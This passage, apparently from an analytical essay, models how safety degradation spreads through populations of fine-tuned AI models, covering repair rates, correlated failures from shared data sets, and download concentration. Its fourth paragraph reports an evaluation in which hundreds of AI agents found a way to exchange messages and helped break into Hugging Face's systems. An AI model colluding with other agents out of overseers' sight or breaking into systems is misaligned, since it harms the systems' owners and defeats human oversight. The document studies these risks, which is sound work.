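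Dalla Riva considers some of these differences harmless to the theory, because engineers who seek the same improvements that selection favors only speed selection up. The theory becomes unreliable if engineers change their goals, if the tests change quickly, or if a model's success depends heavily on which other models exist. Dalla Riva finds the assumptions more plausible for small laboratory populations than for the commercial market.

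Developers who test their models can also repair them, provided somebody notices the problem. Restoring 30% of the degraded models at the end of each round reduces the degraded share by the same proportion as replacing 30% of the population with new safe base models, so the share again settles at 31%. Developers can return to an old version, too. Gilestro compares stored versions to a seed bank, from which a plant population can recover traits that its living members have lost.

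The two-state formula gives an average, which can hide large correlated errors. Suppose 1,000 developers each fine-tune a safe model, and every derivative has an independent 20% chance of being degraded. About 200 will be degraded, and the number will rarely fall outside 160 to 240. Now suppose all the developers use the same data set, which has a 20% chance of degrading all 1,000 models together. The expected number is still 200, but the actual number is either zero or 1,000. Popular data sets and fine-tuning tools make some correlation likely.

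Copies of a single model can also fail together. Brennan and colleagues describe an environment where all copies face the same conditions in each generation, and which rewards finishing the task in 80% of generations and following the rule in the other 20%. A lineage that always finishes the task dies out the first time the environment rewards following the rule. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if 80% of its copies finish the task and 20% follow the rule, even though its average copy is rewarded less often than if every copy finished the task. They also describe an OpenAI evaluation in the summer of 2026 in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents helped break into Hugging Face's systems. The agents had found a way to exchange messages, so their errors were not independent, regardless of how much their shared training contributed.

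Finally, a few models get most of the use. If the 30 or so that account for 95% of downloads on Hugging Face were safe and 91% of the others were degraded, degraded models would still account for less than 5% of downloads. But if one model had a tenth of all downloads and its developer weakened its safety in an update, the degraded share would rise by ten percentage points at once. Biased fine-tuning could therefore change most existing models while barely affecting most users, who depend much more on how a few developers train the popular ones.
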